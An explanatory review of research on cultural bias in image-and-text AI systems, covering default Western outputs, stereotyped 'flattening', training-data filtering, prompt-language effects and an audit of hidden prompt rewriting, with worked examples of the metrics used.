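# Cultural bias in image-and-text AI systems and how cross-cultural evaluation measures it

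## What cultural bias means in systems that handle images and text

An image-and-text AI system is culturally biased if it makes, edits or describes pictures better for people of some cultures than for others. Research on this bias is new. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) searched the literature on culture in generative AI at the start of 2025 and ended up with 27 studies, the oldest from 2023.

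In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested generated images with raters from ten countries. They point out that a model given the prompt (the user's written request) "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" can draw the couple convincingly and still omit the sacred fire and the officiating priest. Such a picture doesn't contradict the prompt, but the fire is central to the ceremony, and anyone who has been to a Hindu wedding will notice that it is missing. Nayak and colleagues therefore distinguish explicit expectations, which the prompt states, from implicit expectations, which the prompt doesn't state but a member of the culture would have.

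*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) gives a more everyday example. Many people would expect chopsticks, not forks, at a traditional Chinese meal, whether or not the prompt mentions them. Implicit expectations are harder to check than explicit ones because somebody has to decide what belongs in the scene, and people from the same culture will not always agree. Chang and Chen accept any picture whose details are broadly believable for the prompt and the setting, rather than treating a single version as correct.

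### How the systems work

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Many do this in two stages. A text encoder, often a language model, converts the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the embedding at every step, until a picture remains. Other models, called autoregressive, build the picture piece by piece. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and adjusting the model until it can predict what noise to remove.

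This roughly explains the missing fire. A ten-word prompt cannot specify every detail of a picture, so the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training pictures. If few of the training pictures with wedding captions show a fire, the model is unlikely to include one.

In some commercial products, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt, usually without showing the user, and the image model receives only the new version. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) call this step prompt revision in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*.

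An image editor takes a picture and an instruction, and has to change some parts of the picture while leaving the rest alone. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can ask it what a picture shows or why a meme is funny.

Many of the measurements in this field rest on embeddings. Two texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

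$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$. The products sum to $12 + 12 = 24$, and each vector has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. The two vectors point almost the same way. With $c = (4, -3)$ in place of $b$, the products cancel and the similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

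CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, places images and sentences in a shared space, so researchers can compute the cosine similarity between an image and its prompt. A high value means the two match overall, but it is weak evidence about the sacred fire, which the prompt never mentions.

### Four kinds of failure

Researchers use "cultural bias" for several problems, and a fix for one of them may do nothing for the others.

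The most obvious form of cultural bias is lower accuracy for some cultures than for others. In online workshops that Kiden and colleagues ran with 34 people, participants gave the example of canjeero, a Somali flatbread, which a model may draw as chapati or Ethiopian injera. They would rather be told that the model had no information. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a test of open image models on six countries, includes generated images that mix Chinese and Japanese styles and others that get Korean dress wrong. Such mistakes amount to bias only if they are more common for some cultures than for others, which is the case for text, at least. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) surveys 90 studies of language models, and almost all of those that compare regions or languages found that the models leaned towards Western culture or English, or performed better on them.

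Another problem is that pictures tend to look American when the prompt names no culture. Participants in the workshops found that "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs. *Exposing Blindspots* measured this default by giving five models prompts for six countries, plus the same prompts with no country, and comparing how each set of pictures spread across clusters of similar images. The no-country pictures came closest to the American ones, with a proximity of 0.892 (95 percent confidence interval 0.844 to 0.931). The next closest pair, China and Korea, scored 0.888. Because the United States was the only Western country in the test, the default could be broadly Western rather than specifically American. Some workshop participants accepted that a vague prompt needs a default, and objected only that it was always Western.

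Urman and colleagues borrow a term from linguistics and call the default culture "unmarked", because it needs no label. Markedness is how far a system's output for a named culture differs from its output when no culture is named. They compute it as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so the vectors $a$ and $b$ above would give 0.04. High markedness is not a fault in itself, since a living room in Italy should look different from one generated without naming a country. The concern is whether markedness is much higher for some countries than for others.

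Naming the culture in a prompt can cause the opposite problem. A user in Nairobi who adds "in Kenya" to avoid American-looking results may get wildlife instead. This is flattening, which means reducing a culture to a few features that appear whatever the subject of the prompt. Urman and colleagues treat stereotyping as a subtype of flattening in which those features are also familiar clichés. *Culture in Action* (2025), a study of how image models draw social activities, lists the features that the models exaggerate. For Brazil, favela backgrounds and too many flags are among the top three for both celebrations and eating. Images of Chinese celebrations had red lanterns, silk robes and pagoda-style roofs. French ones had chateaux and the Eiffel Tower, which suggests that Western countries can also be flattened when a prompt names them.

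The widest count of this kind, in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025), covers 206 nationalities. Alsudais prompted two image models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for pictures of people cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Traditional attire appeared in 28.4 percent of the 2,060 images overall and in 70.4 percent of those for the Middle East and North Africa. Some of these images may be accurate, since people in some countries do cook or drink coffee in traditional dress, and the study has no count of what they actually wear. The sports images partly address this objection, because 15.9 percent of them showed somebody in clothes that were impractical for jogging or soccer, and that share also varied by region. Gemini, the newer model, showed traditional attire somewhat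 less often than DALL-E 3 (25.7 percent against 31.1) but impractical clothes more often (18.2 percent against 13.6).

Adapting existing content raises a further problem because the new version must be faithful to the original. Suppose somebody wants a Chinese version of an American greeting card with a joke about a burnt Thanksgiving turkey. Swapping the turkey for a roast duck makes the card look more Chinese, but the joke depends on a family meal that people dread ruining. Roast duck has no such associations, so the joke is lost. Transcreation means adapting content so that its purpose and effect survive even if its words and images change. *DIWALI* (2025), a study of how language models adapt text for Indian readers, uses a similar standard, under which the new version should be faithful to the source and also move its new audience. *Exposing Blindspots* found that image editors tend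 to manage only surface swaps, such as a new colour palette or a generic prop.

### Countries as a stand-in for culture

Most of these results group cultures by country, as is normal in the field. Of the 90 studies in the 2024 survey, 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. The reasons are largely practical, since researchers can recruit raters by nationality and reference works describe customs country by country. Urman and colleagues use slightly finer categories that pair countries with languages, so Spanish appears once with Mexico and once with Spain. An output's cultural context is the country, or the pairing of country and language, for which a system makes the output and people judge it.

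Using country as a stand-in for culture has a better justification than convenience. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, note that schools, media and political institutions have mostly stopped at the border, so people within a country might be expected to come to share values. But the stand-in works only if people within a country differ little from each other and people in different countries differ a lot. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80 percent of the variation lay within countries. Some borders never enclosed a single culture. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

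Some of the best evidence on the other side also comes from Africa. In 2012 the cross-cultural researchers Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede compared survey answers from 64 administrative regions in seven African countries, and 58 of the regions (90.6 percent) grouped with others from their own nation. Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, suspected that the choice of regions had raised this share. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will score the same however different the groups are. When van Pinxteren compared ethnolinguistic groups instead, the share fell to 67.4 percent, or 126 of 187 groups in 26 countries. All nine groups in Botswana clustered together. In Nigeria four of the six did, while the Igbo and the Ibibio each clustered elsewhere. Van Pinxteren also had to use a different survey, so the change from regions to ethnolinguistic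 groups may not explain the whole drop.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Taras and colleagues looked at variation that includes differences between individuals, while the African studies compared group averages, which remove most of those differences. You can learn about the average from a country label and still know little about any one person. None of these studies measured what people wear, eat or put in a wedding photograph, so the 80 percent figure does not apply directly to pictures.

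The most visible loss in image and text systems is of regional differences within a country. *DIWALI* traced the origins of the foods that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, substituted when it adapted text for India. Most came from four states (Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab) and none from the Northeast. All of them would pass a test of whether the food is Indian. *TALES* (2025), a study of stories that language models write about India, found that misrepresentation was worse for people from less well-known regions and in Indian languages with less digital text.

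AI systems can leave out minorities altogether. A participant from Myanmar in workshops that Kiden and colleagues ran had tried almost every AI platform to get a picture of Rohingya culture, but even the faces were wrong. A system could fail in this way and still have a good average score for Myanmar.

Nayak and colleagues' rules for recruiting raters excluded diasporas. Raters had to have been born in the country they represented, hold its nationality, have spent most of their childhood there and still live there, though the residence rule was relaxed for China. Somebody who grew up in Chennai and now lives in Toronto would qualify for neither the Indian pool nor the Canadian one. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that using national borders may overlook minority and diaspora communities.

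Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object that benchmarks stay fixed while cultures change. *Exposing Blindspots* addresses part of this problem by writing each prompt three ways, with "traditional", with "modern" and with neither, so that an old-fashioned picture doesn't pass as a current one. Chang and Chen respond to the whole problem by treating country labels as contexts for evaluation, without claiming that a country has one unified culture. This is a sensible way to read the labels, but it doesn't address the Rohingya participant's case.

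### Rating scales and correlation

Most evaluations of cultural bias rely on people giving scores, usually on a Likert scale, which typically runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). In *Exposing Blindspots*, raters judged only pictures of their own country and scored each one separately for image quality and cultural representation. Researchers generally average such scores, which assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and that different people use the numbers in the same way. Neither assumption is certain. Nayak and colleagues had raters score how well an image matched its prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. Two raters made nearly the same complaint about a picture of a Polish family meal, that the dumplings were not proper pierogi, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5.

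Researchers compute a correlation to see whether two sets of scores agree. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no such relation, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls. Three versions are common. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman uses only their rank order. Kendall compares every possible pair of items. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both sets minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

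Suppose people rate five images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an automatic judge (a formula or model that scores outputs in place of human raters) gives the same images 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The two sets of scores disagree only on the order of the third and fourth images. The Pearson correlation is 0.88 and the Spearman correlation is 0.90. The Kendall correlation is 0.80, because nine of the ten possible pairs of images are in the same order in both sets and one is not. Since the three measures give different results for the same scores, a Kendall figure from one study is not comparable with a Spearman figure from another.

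Correlation can also show what people care about when they rate images. In the data that Nayak and colleagues collected, the overall score had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with how well the image matched the prompt, and only 0.45 with image quality. However, correlation does not measure how high or low the scores are. If an automatic judge rated every image one point higher than people did, the correlation between their scores would still be 1.

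## How training data and the language of the prompt shape the image

A text-to-image model relies on its training pictures for whatever the prompt leaves out. Its output therefore depends on which pictures people publish on the web and which captions remain after a web archive is filtered into a training set.

### From web page to training set

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) describe in *Who's in and who's out?* how curators built DataComp, a public research dataset, and LAION, the similar collection behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The curators start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and take every image that has alt-text, a short description in the page's code for people who can't see the image. This excludes 22.1 percent of the images on the home pages of the million most popular websites. Many site owners also write alt-text for search engines rather than for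 readers. The curators then download the images, drop duplicates and remove pairs that look sexual or toxic. At this stage, DataComp had 12.8 billion pairs of image and text.

Most of those pairs then fail a quality filter. The curators compute the CLIP similarity between each image and its text and discard the pair if the score is too low. The threshold for LAION's main English subset was 0.28, while DataComp kept the top 30 percent. CLIP was trained on 400 million English captions, so a Turkish caption can get a low score even if it describes its picture perfectly. The filter therefore keeps English pairs at a higher rate, even where no rule excludes other languages.

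Hong and colleagues found that the filter kept data about Western countries more often than data about other countries. It also removed some groups that were already scarce at higher rates than common ones. To see how this compounds, suppose that a pool has 900 Western pairs and 100 others, and that the filter keeps 35 percent of the Western pairs but only 20 percent of the rest. That leaves 315 and 20, and the non-Western share has dropped from 10 percent to 6. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

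### Which countries the captions mention

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) measured which countries are represented in three image datasets with English captions. They collected captions containing one of 20 common words, such as "house", "kitchen" or "wedding dress", checked that the image showed the thing named, and had a language model infer the country from any place names in the caption. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 percent of the captions that gave a location, compared with 3.8 percent for African countries and 1.8 percent for South American countries. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82) and, in LAION, only weakly with its population (0.26). South America's share also depends heavily on caption language, rising to 26.4 percent in LAION's Spanish captions.

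A country's measured share of the training data also depends on how images are matched to countries. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a search of an earlier LAION dataset for country names, in which the United States ranked third overall but first among images that showed people. Searching for country names probably understates the American share, because a caption is more likely to mention Brooklyn than the United States. Basu and colleagues avoid this problem by mapping cities and regions to countries.

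However, more than half of the captions in each of their English datasets name no place, rising to over 80 percent for kitchens and living rooms. These captions matter most for which culture a model shows by default, because a prompt like "a kitchen" also names no place. Nobody knows where those kitchens are. The share that is American could be even higher than among the captions that do name a place, if people seldom name their own country when writing for others who live there, but that is a guess.

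Even when captions name a country, they can teach a model a narrow version of it. Norway appears more often than Mexico in LAION's English captions, but its pictures are less varied, and most show mountains, scenery or bridges. A model that learns "Norway" from these pictures has little information about what a Norwegian office looks like. This is a plausible cause of flattening, and adding more pictures of the same kind would not fix it.

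The model then narrows the variety of images further. Basu and colleagues generated 250 pictures for each combination of thing and country with Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early model trained only on LAION's English subset. The real pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, which were moderately realistic but covered almost none of the real pictures' range. Indian cars came out old and battered even though the dataset had Indian cars of many kinds, so a shortage of pictures cannot explain that result by itself.

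### What happens when the data change

Showing that the data cause the bias requires training the same model on different data, because counting captions cannot establish the cause. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *No Filter*, training CLIP-style recognition models on three versions of a large web dataset. The first had only image-caption pairs in English, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had the second version's images with every caption machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the researchers trained each version three times to check that the differences were not due to chance.

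Training on worldwide pictures with captions translated into English gave higher scores than training on English-only data on all four tests of geographically varied images, by between 1.0 and 5.6 percentage points. The biggest gain was on landmarks, where the score rose from 43.8 to 49.5 percent. An English-only model had labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower. Both versions used only English text, so the gain must come from the additional pictures and what their captions describe, rather than from understanding more languages.

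Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test made up mostly of Western photographs, fell from 70.4 to 68.2 percent. Curators choose their filters by scores on tests like ImageNet, which helps explain why English filtering lasted. On photographs of household objects, the worldwide data narrowed the accuracy gap between the poorest and richest homes only from 32.5 points to 27.4.

Pouget and colleagues conclude that models trained first on English data stay behind even after further training on worldwide data. But on landmark recognition, a model that used worldwide data for the last third of its training reached 49.2 percent, almost the same as one that used it throughout. Adding worldwide data late can therefore work, although a third of the training run is a lot of data.

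These models recognise images rather than generate them. The result probably applies in part to image generators, since several use a CLIP-style text encoder, but a system that can recognise a landmark may still draw it badly.

### The same request in different languages

A user who writes in Japanese may get a worse picture because the text encoder cannot process Japanese. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) found weak results for Japanese prompts in FLUX.1, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3, and suggested that English-only encoders were the cause. This problem is fairly easy to fix. *MuLan* (2024) adapted image generators to more than 110 languages by attaching a ready-made multilingual encoder and training on a small amount of English data. The average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt was 37.6 for the other languages, compared with 38.6 for English. Model size is not the main obstacle, since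 *NeoBabel* (2025), with 2 billion parameters, produced more consistent pictures across languages than models with 7 or 8 billion.

Translation errors can distort comparisons between languages. Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, built an early benchmark that asks models to draw the same concrete nouns in several languages. Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation?*, found translation errors in the benchmark's Spanish, Japanese and Chinese lists. If a prompt contains the wrong noun, a model that draws that noun correctly is still marked as failing.

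*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduced LingT2I, the broadest recent benchmark, with 33,000 prompts in 10 widely used languages. It tests both what a picture shows and how well the model writes words inside it. Quality was unequal across languages, and the ranking of languages depended on what the benchmark measured. *WeGenBench* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. It found a persistent gap between Chinese and English prompts, but most models drew Chinese characters slightly better than English words, probably because the Chinese strings in the test were shorter. LingT2I also found that the content of the pictures changed with the language of the prompt, in ways that reflect the cultures of its speakers.

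Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, examined what happens when the language of a prompt and the culture it names pull in different directions. They asked seven models for pictures of people from 171 cultures, in 14 languages. Take a Finnish prompt for "a German person". Let $e$ be the embedding of the picture, $s_c$ the average embedding of all the pictures of Germans, and $s_l$ the average for all the pictures from Finnish prompts. Their score is

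$$\text{SoS} = \cos(s_c, e) - \cos(s_l, e)$$

If the picture has a similarity of 0.60 to the German average and 0.70 to the Finnish one, the score is −0.10, which means the language of the prompt influenced the picture more than its meaning did. Six of the seven models had small negative average scores, from −0.048 to −0.007. The exception was AltDiffusion-m9, a nine-language version of the multilingual model described in *AltDiffusion* (2023), which averaged 0.05.

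Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, regardless of who the person in the picture was supposed to be. When Holtermann and colleagues generated pictures from successive layers of two text encoders, the influence of the prompt's language mostly grew in the later layers. They suspect that an encoder with little experience of a language relies on its surface form. Some results had no obvious link to any culture. For example, the model Kandinsky 3 often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes from prompts in Hindi, Amharic and several East Asian languages.

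Language seems to have much less effect on the social values that a picture conveys. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, gave six recent systems prompts that leave a value open, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. A picture might show the teacher leading from the front or leaning in to listen. Language models looked for visible evidence of each value, and the score for a pair of opposed values A and B was

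$$S = \frac{n_{A} - n_{B}}{n_{A} + n_{B} + n_{\text{both}}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count pictures that support only one of the two values. With 60 pictures that show only equality, 20 that show only hierarchy and 20 that show both, the score is 0.4. All six systems leaned the same way on all six pairs, for example towards equality and individual autonomy. Switching from English to Chinese never reversed a leaning. Naming China as the setting had more effect, but mostly on the strength of a leaning, not its direction. Several of these systems rewrite prompts before drawing, which may hide part of the effect of language.

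### Finding and amplifying cultural features

If a Turkish prompt for a metal jug produces a jug that could come from anywhere, the model may never have learned what Turkish jugs look like, or it may have learned this and not used it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Culture Fades*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, that the model does have this knowledge.

Researchers collected 7,932 photographs from 15 language regions and wrote two captions for each, one with only the noun and one that also named the culture. They used both kinds of caption, in the local language, as prompts for two multilingual image generators, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion. Two vision-language models then classified each generated picture as one of the 15 regions or "unrecognisable", and the score is the percentage classified correctly. Random guessing would score about 6%. Naming the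 culture raised AltDiffusion's score from 23.1% to 44.4% and PEA-Diffusion's from 21.7% to 35.6%.

To locate the source of the difference, Shi and colleagues first looked for the layer of the text encoder where cultural words have the most influence on the noun. Attention is the weight that one word has in the encoder's processing of another. For each layer $l$ they averaged the attention between the cultural words and the noun, $CA$, and compared $N$ pairs of prompts:

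$$\Delta CA(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[CA(P_{\text{cult},i},\, l) - CA(P_{\text{noun},i},\, l)\right]$$

A noun-only prompt has no cultural words, so its term is presumably zero. The difference peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.

Shi and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to that layer. This small network re-expresses the layer's activity as a long list of features, which they call neurons, with only a few active at once. They scored each feature by multiplying the share of cultural prompts on which it was active by its average strength. A feature active on 80 percent of the prompts with an average strength of 0.5 scores 0.4, while one active on 10 percent with a strength of 2 scores 0.2. They kept the few highest-scoring features for each culture and dropped any that also responded strongly to nouns alone.

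They then tried two changes. The simpler one needs no training of the image model. It multiplies the chosen features by about seven while the model processes a noun-only prompt, then converts the result back into the layer's normal form. The other adds a small module at the same layer and trains only that module, for 2,000 steps, so that noun-only prompts produce pictures closer to the collected photographs.

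| Condition | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Noun only | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Noun only, cultural features amplified | 33.9 | 30.1 |
| Noun only, added module trained | 36.6 | 32.7 |
| Culture named | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| Culture named, cultural features switched off | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Culture named, random features switched off | 33.0 | 42.5 |

Amplifying random features did not help, and switching off the chosen ones lowered PEA-Diffusion's score almost to chance, so the chosen features do matter for producing recognisably cultural pictures. But the score measures only whether a judge can identify a picture's culture, so an inaccurate picture, such as a jug with a national flag on it, would score very well. Shi and colleagues had experts remove stereotyped photographs from the benchmark, which reduces the risk of stereotypes in the training pictures but doesn't stop the amplified model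 from producing clichés.

The paper found that prompt language had too little influence, while Holtermann and colleagues found that it had too much. The prompts partly explain this apparent contradiction, because one study named a culture and the other mostly relied on language to imply it. Both studies also tested AltDiffusion, though possibly in different versions, and their results for it are compatible. Holtermann and colleagues found that their version mostly followed the meaning of a prompt more than its language, and a model like that would produce a generic jug when asked for a jug in Turkish.

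The studies also differ on what a good model should do. Holtermann and colleagues think it depends on the request. The image for "the house of the president" could reasonably vary with the language of the prompt, while the image for "a medieval knight" should not. Shi and colleagues instead tie each language to one region, and in their benchmark French stands for parts of Africa. A user in Lyon who asks in French for an elegant dress might not want an African design.

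### Missing or unused knowledge

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) described the cultural gap as a problem of missing knowledge, in which quality drops when a prompt contains cultural elements that are rare in the training set. Shi and colleagues hypothesize that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. They offer several lines of support for this but don't claim to have proved it. To compare the two explanations, we can say that a model has knowledge of a thing if some prompt or internal adjustment makes it draw the thing correctly without further training.

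By this standard, the amplification result is good evidence that some knowledge goes unused, because the image model received no new training images. The effect of naming the culture in the prompt also supports this conclusion. Struppek and colleagues (2024), cited by Holtermann and colleagues, also found that replacing one letter of a prompt with a lookalike from another script can bring in imagery from the culture that uses the script. An image model could hardly produce that imagery if it had never learned it.

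The trained module is weaker evidence because it learned from new photographs and may have added knowledge to the model. On 100 captions outside the benchmark, amplification raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15 to 22, while the trained module raised it to 35. The difference could arise because the model learned something from the photographs, or just because training finds a better setting than multiplying a few features by hand.

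Unused knowledge does not explain some failures well. Even when the caption named the culture, the judges could not correctly place more than half of AltDiffusion's pictures. Some of these pictures must show things that look much the same everywhere, but probably not all of them do. Most of the 15 regions also have widely spoken languages with plenty of pictures online, such as Chinese, German and Spanish, so these are the regions models are most likely to have knowledge about. The workshop participant who failed to get Rohingya faces from almost every AI platform had named the culture each time. Missing pictures seem the more likely cause there, and the experiment by Pouget and colleagues shows that adding pictures can supply what a recognition model lacks.

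So both explanations are probably right, for different cultures and different details. A better test would use a generator with public training data. Researchers could count how often each cultural detail occurs in the captioned training pictures, amplify the generator's cultural features, and have people from the culture check whether the detail appears and is correct. If the knowledge is mainly unused, amplification should help with rare details almost as much as with common ones. If it is mainly missing, amplification should help less the fewer examples there are, and should produce more clichés instead, such as extra marigolds at a Hindu wedding that still has no sacred fire.

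If a model has cultural knowledge but doesn't use it, it needs better cues, which may come from the user, from a system that rewrites the prompt, or from a change inside the model. These fixes take little computing power, and Shi and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. A model that lacks the knowledge needs new training pictures with accurate captions, and filters that don't discard them. Pouget and colleagues found that changing the data late in training takes less than a twelfth of the computing needed to train again from the start, but developers still have to find the pictures.

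## How hidden prompt revision adds stereotypes

Many commercial image generators already add cues to the user's prompt by having a language model rewrite it before generating an image. Urman and colleagues collected thousands of these rewritten prompts. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 for "a lawyer in Finland", the language model placed the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings with a subtle Finnish flag motif. For an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3's revision added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

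### Why companies rewrite prompts

Image generators revise prompts mainly to improve picture quality. The example in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* is a prompt for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. Google's language model added a white shirt, a black bow tie, a swirling background and dramatic lighting. Longer prompts like this usually produce better pictures, but when the prompt describes people, the added details often have cultural content. For "a person dressed for a party in Morocco", the revision for Google's Imagen 4 specified an embroidered silk kaftan, elaborate gold jewellery and a lavish traditional house.

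Safety is the other reason. According to Microsoft's *prompt transformation*, the revision also adds safety guidance, and a content filter then checks the prompt.

Users have little control over this step. OpenAI's documentation for DALL-E 3, as quoted by a developer in the forum post *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, offered no way to turn the rewriting off and suggested asking in the prompt for no added detail. Google Cloud lets developers switch its rewriter off, but it is on by default for Imagen 4, and the company warns that pictures may get worse without it. Developers can usually read the rewritten prompt, though Google returns it only if the original has fewer than 30 words. People who use the ordinary websites can't see it. Around March 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stopped returning its rewritten prompts even to developers, so Urman and colleagues had to exclude its system from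 their audit.

### The WORLDVIEW audit

The audit uses a benchmark called WORLDVIEW, which starts from 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room". Researchers from 12 national backgrounds helped write the prompts, which include 20 for each of 14 subjects, such as housing, politics, holidays and policing. Each prompt has one English version that names no country and 31 versions for different pairings of language and country, for a total of 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts. The version for Italy, for example, is the Italian for "a living room in Italy". Native speakers checked the translations.

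Urman and colleagues sent all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 refused some prompts, more often for some countries than others, which left 8,808 revisions from DALL-E 3 and 8,855 from GPT-Image-1.5 to analyse. The researchers could choose which language model rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-1.5, and they chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small one. ChatGPT users may have received revisions from a larger model, so the GPT-Image-1.5 results might not match what they saw.

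The markedness score compares two revisions of the same prompt, one with a country and one without:

$$\text{Markedness}(p,m,c) = 1 - \cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\; e(p,m,c)\big)$$

Here $e(p,m,c)$ is the embedding of the text that system $m$ writes for prompt $p$ in context $c$, and $\varnothing$ means the prompt names no country. The score for a context is the average over its prompts.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom came next at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland with Finnish prompts had the highest, up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and contexts in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. Kendall correlations between the systems' rankings ranged from 0.57 to 0.67, so any two systems ordered roughly 80 percent of context pairs the same way. Revision length explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation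 in markedness.

Since high markedness can be appropriate, the audit also has a score for flattening. To compute it, Urman and colleagues took the words that each revision added to the original prompt and removed place names, including landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower. They ranked the remaining words by TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high for words that are frequent in one context and rare in the others. Prevalence is the share of a context's different added words that score above a threshold. Spread is the share of the 280 prompts whose revisions contain at least one of the context's ten highest-scoring words. The flattening score is the mean of the two:

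$$\text{Flattening}(m,c) = \frac{\text{Prevalence}(m,c) + \text{Spread}(m,c)}{2}$$

Finland with Swedish prompts scored 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages and all three systems. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. In the Swiss and Nordic contexts, only 15 to 22 percent of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of revisions. That share can be high even if no single word, such as "snow", appears in most revisions. If each of ten words appeared independently in 15 percent of revisions, about 80 percent of revisions would contain at least one of them.

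These are the five highest-scoring words for some of the contexts:

| Context (language) | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine |
| Switzerland (German) | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley | alps, alpine, mountain, snow, chalet |
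| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos |
| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid |

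Further down the lists, Switzerland also gets chocolate and fondue, and Egypt gets "pharaonic". Finland's winter words appeared even in revisions of prompts about advertising, politics and family life. The revision of a prompt for a person doing sports in Egypt described a runner on the banks of the Nile with pyramids in the background. The lists differ somewhat between systems. Sombreros and mariachis are missing from GPT-Image-1.5's top ten for Mexico, but "pyramid" comes first for Egypt in all three systems.

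Urman and colleagues judged which words were stereotypes by reading the lists themselves, and they acknowledge that people from these countries might judge differently. Using an existing list of stereotypes would not necessarily solve this problem. Holtermann and colleagues compared generated pictures with SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes whose only visual entry for Finnish is the sauna. "Sauna" is not among any system's top ten words for Finland, and the snow and birches would not count as stereotypes under SeeGULL. This probably reflects a gap in the dataset rather than a lack of stereotypes in the systems' output.

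### A problem with the flattening score

Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, and that they chose an arithmetic mean over a geometric one to penalise imbalance between the two. But an arithmetic mean doesn't do this. Compare a context with a prevalence of 0.20 and a spread of 0.90 with one that has 0.50 for both:

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.90}{2} = 0.55 \qquad \frac{0.50 + 0.50}{2} = 0.50$$

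The unbalanced context gets the higher score. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, reverses the order:

$$\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.90} \approx 0.42 \qquad \sqrt{0.50 \times 0.50} = 0.50$$

The unbalanced case is close to the real figures for Finland and Switzerland. With a geometric mean, the Swiss and Nordic contexts would score between about 0.34 and 0.46, and some other contexts might overtake them. The researchers tested how much the ranking depends on the threshold and the number of top words. It stayed fairly stable, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.77 with the original ranking. They did not report a test with a different mean.

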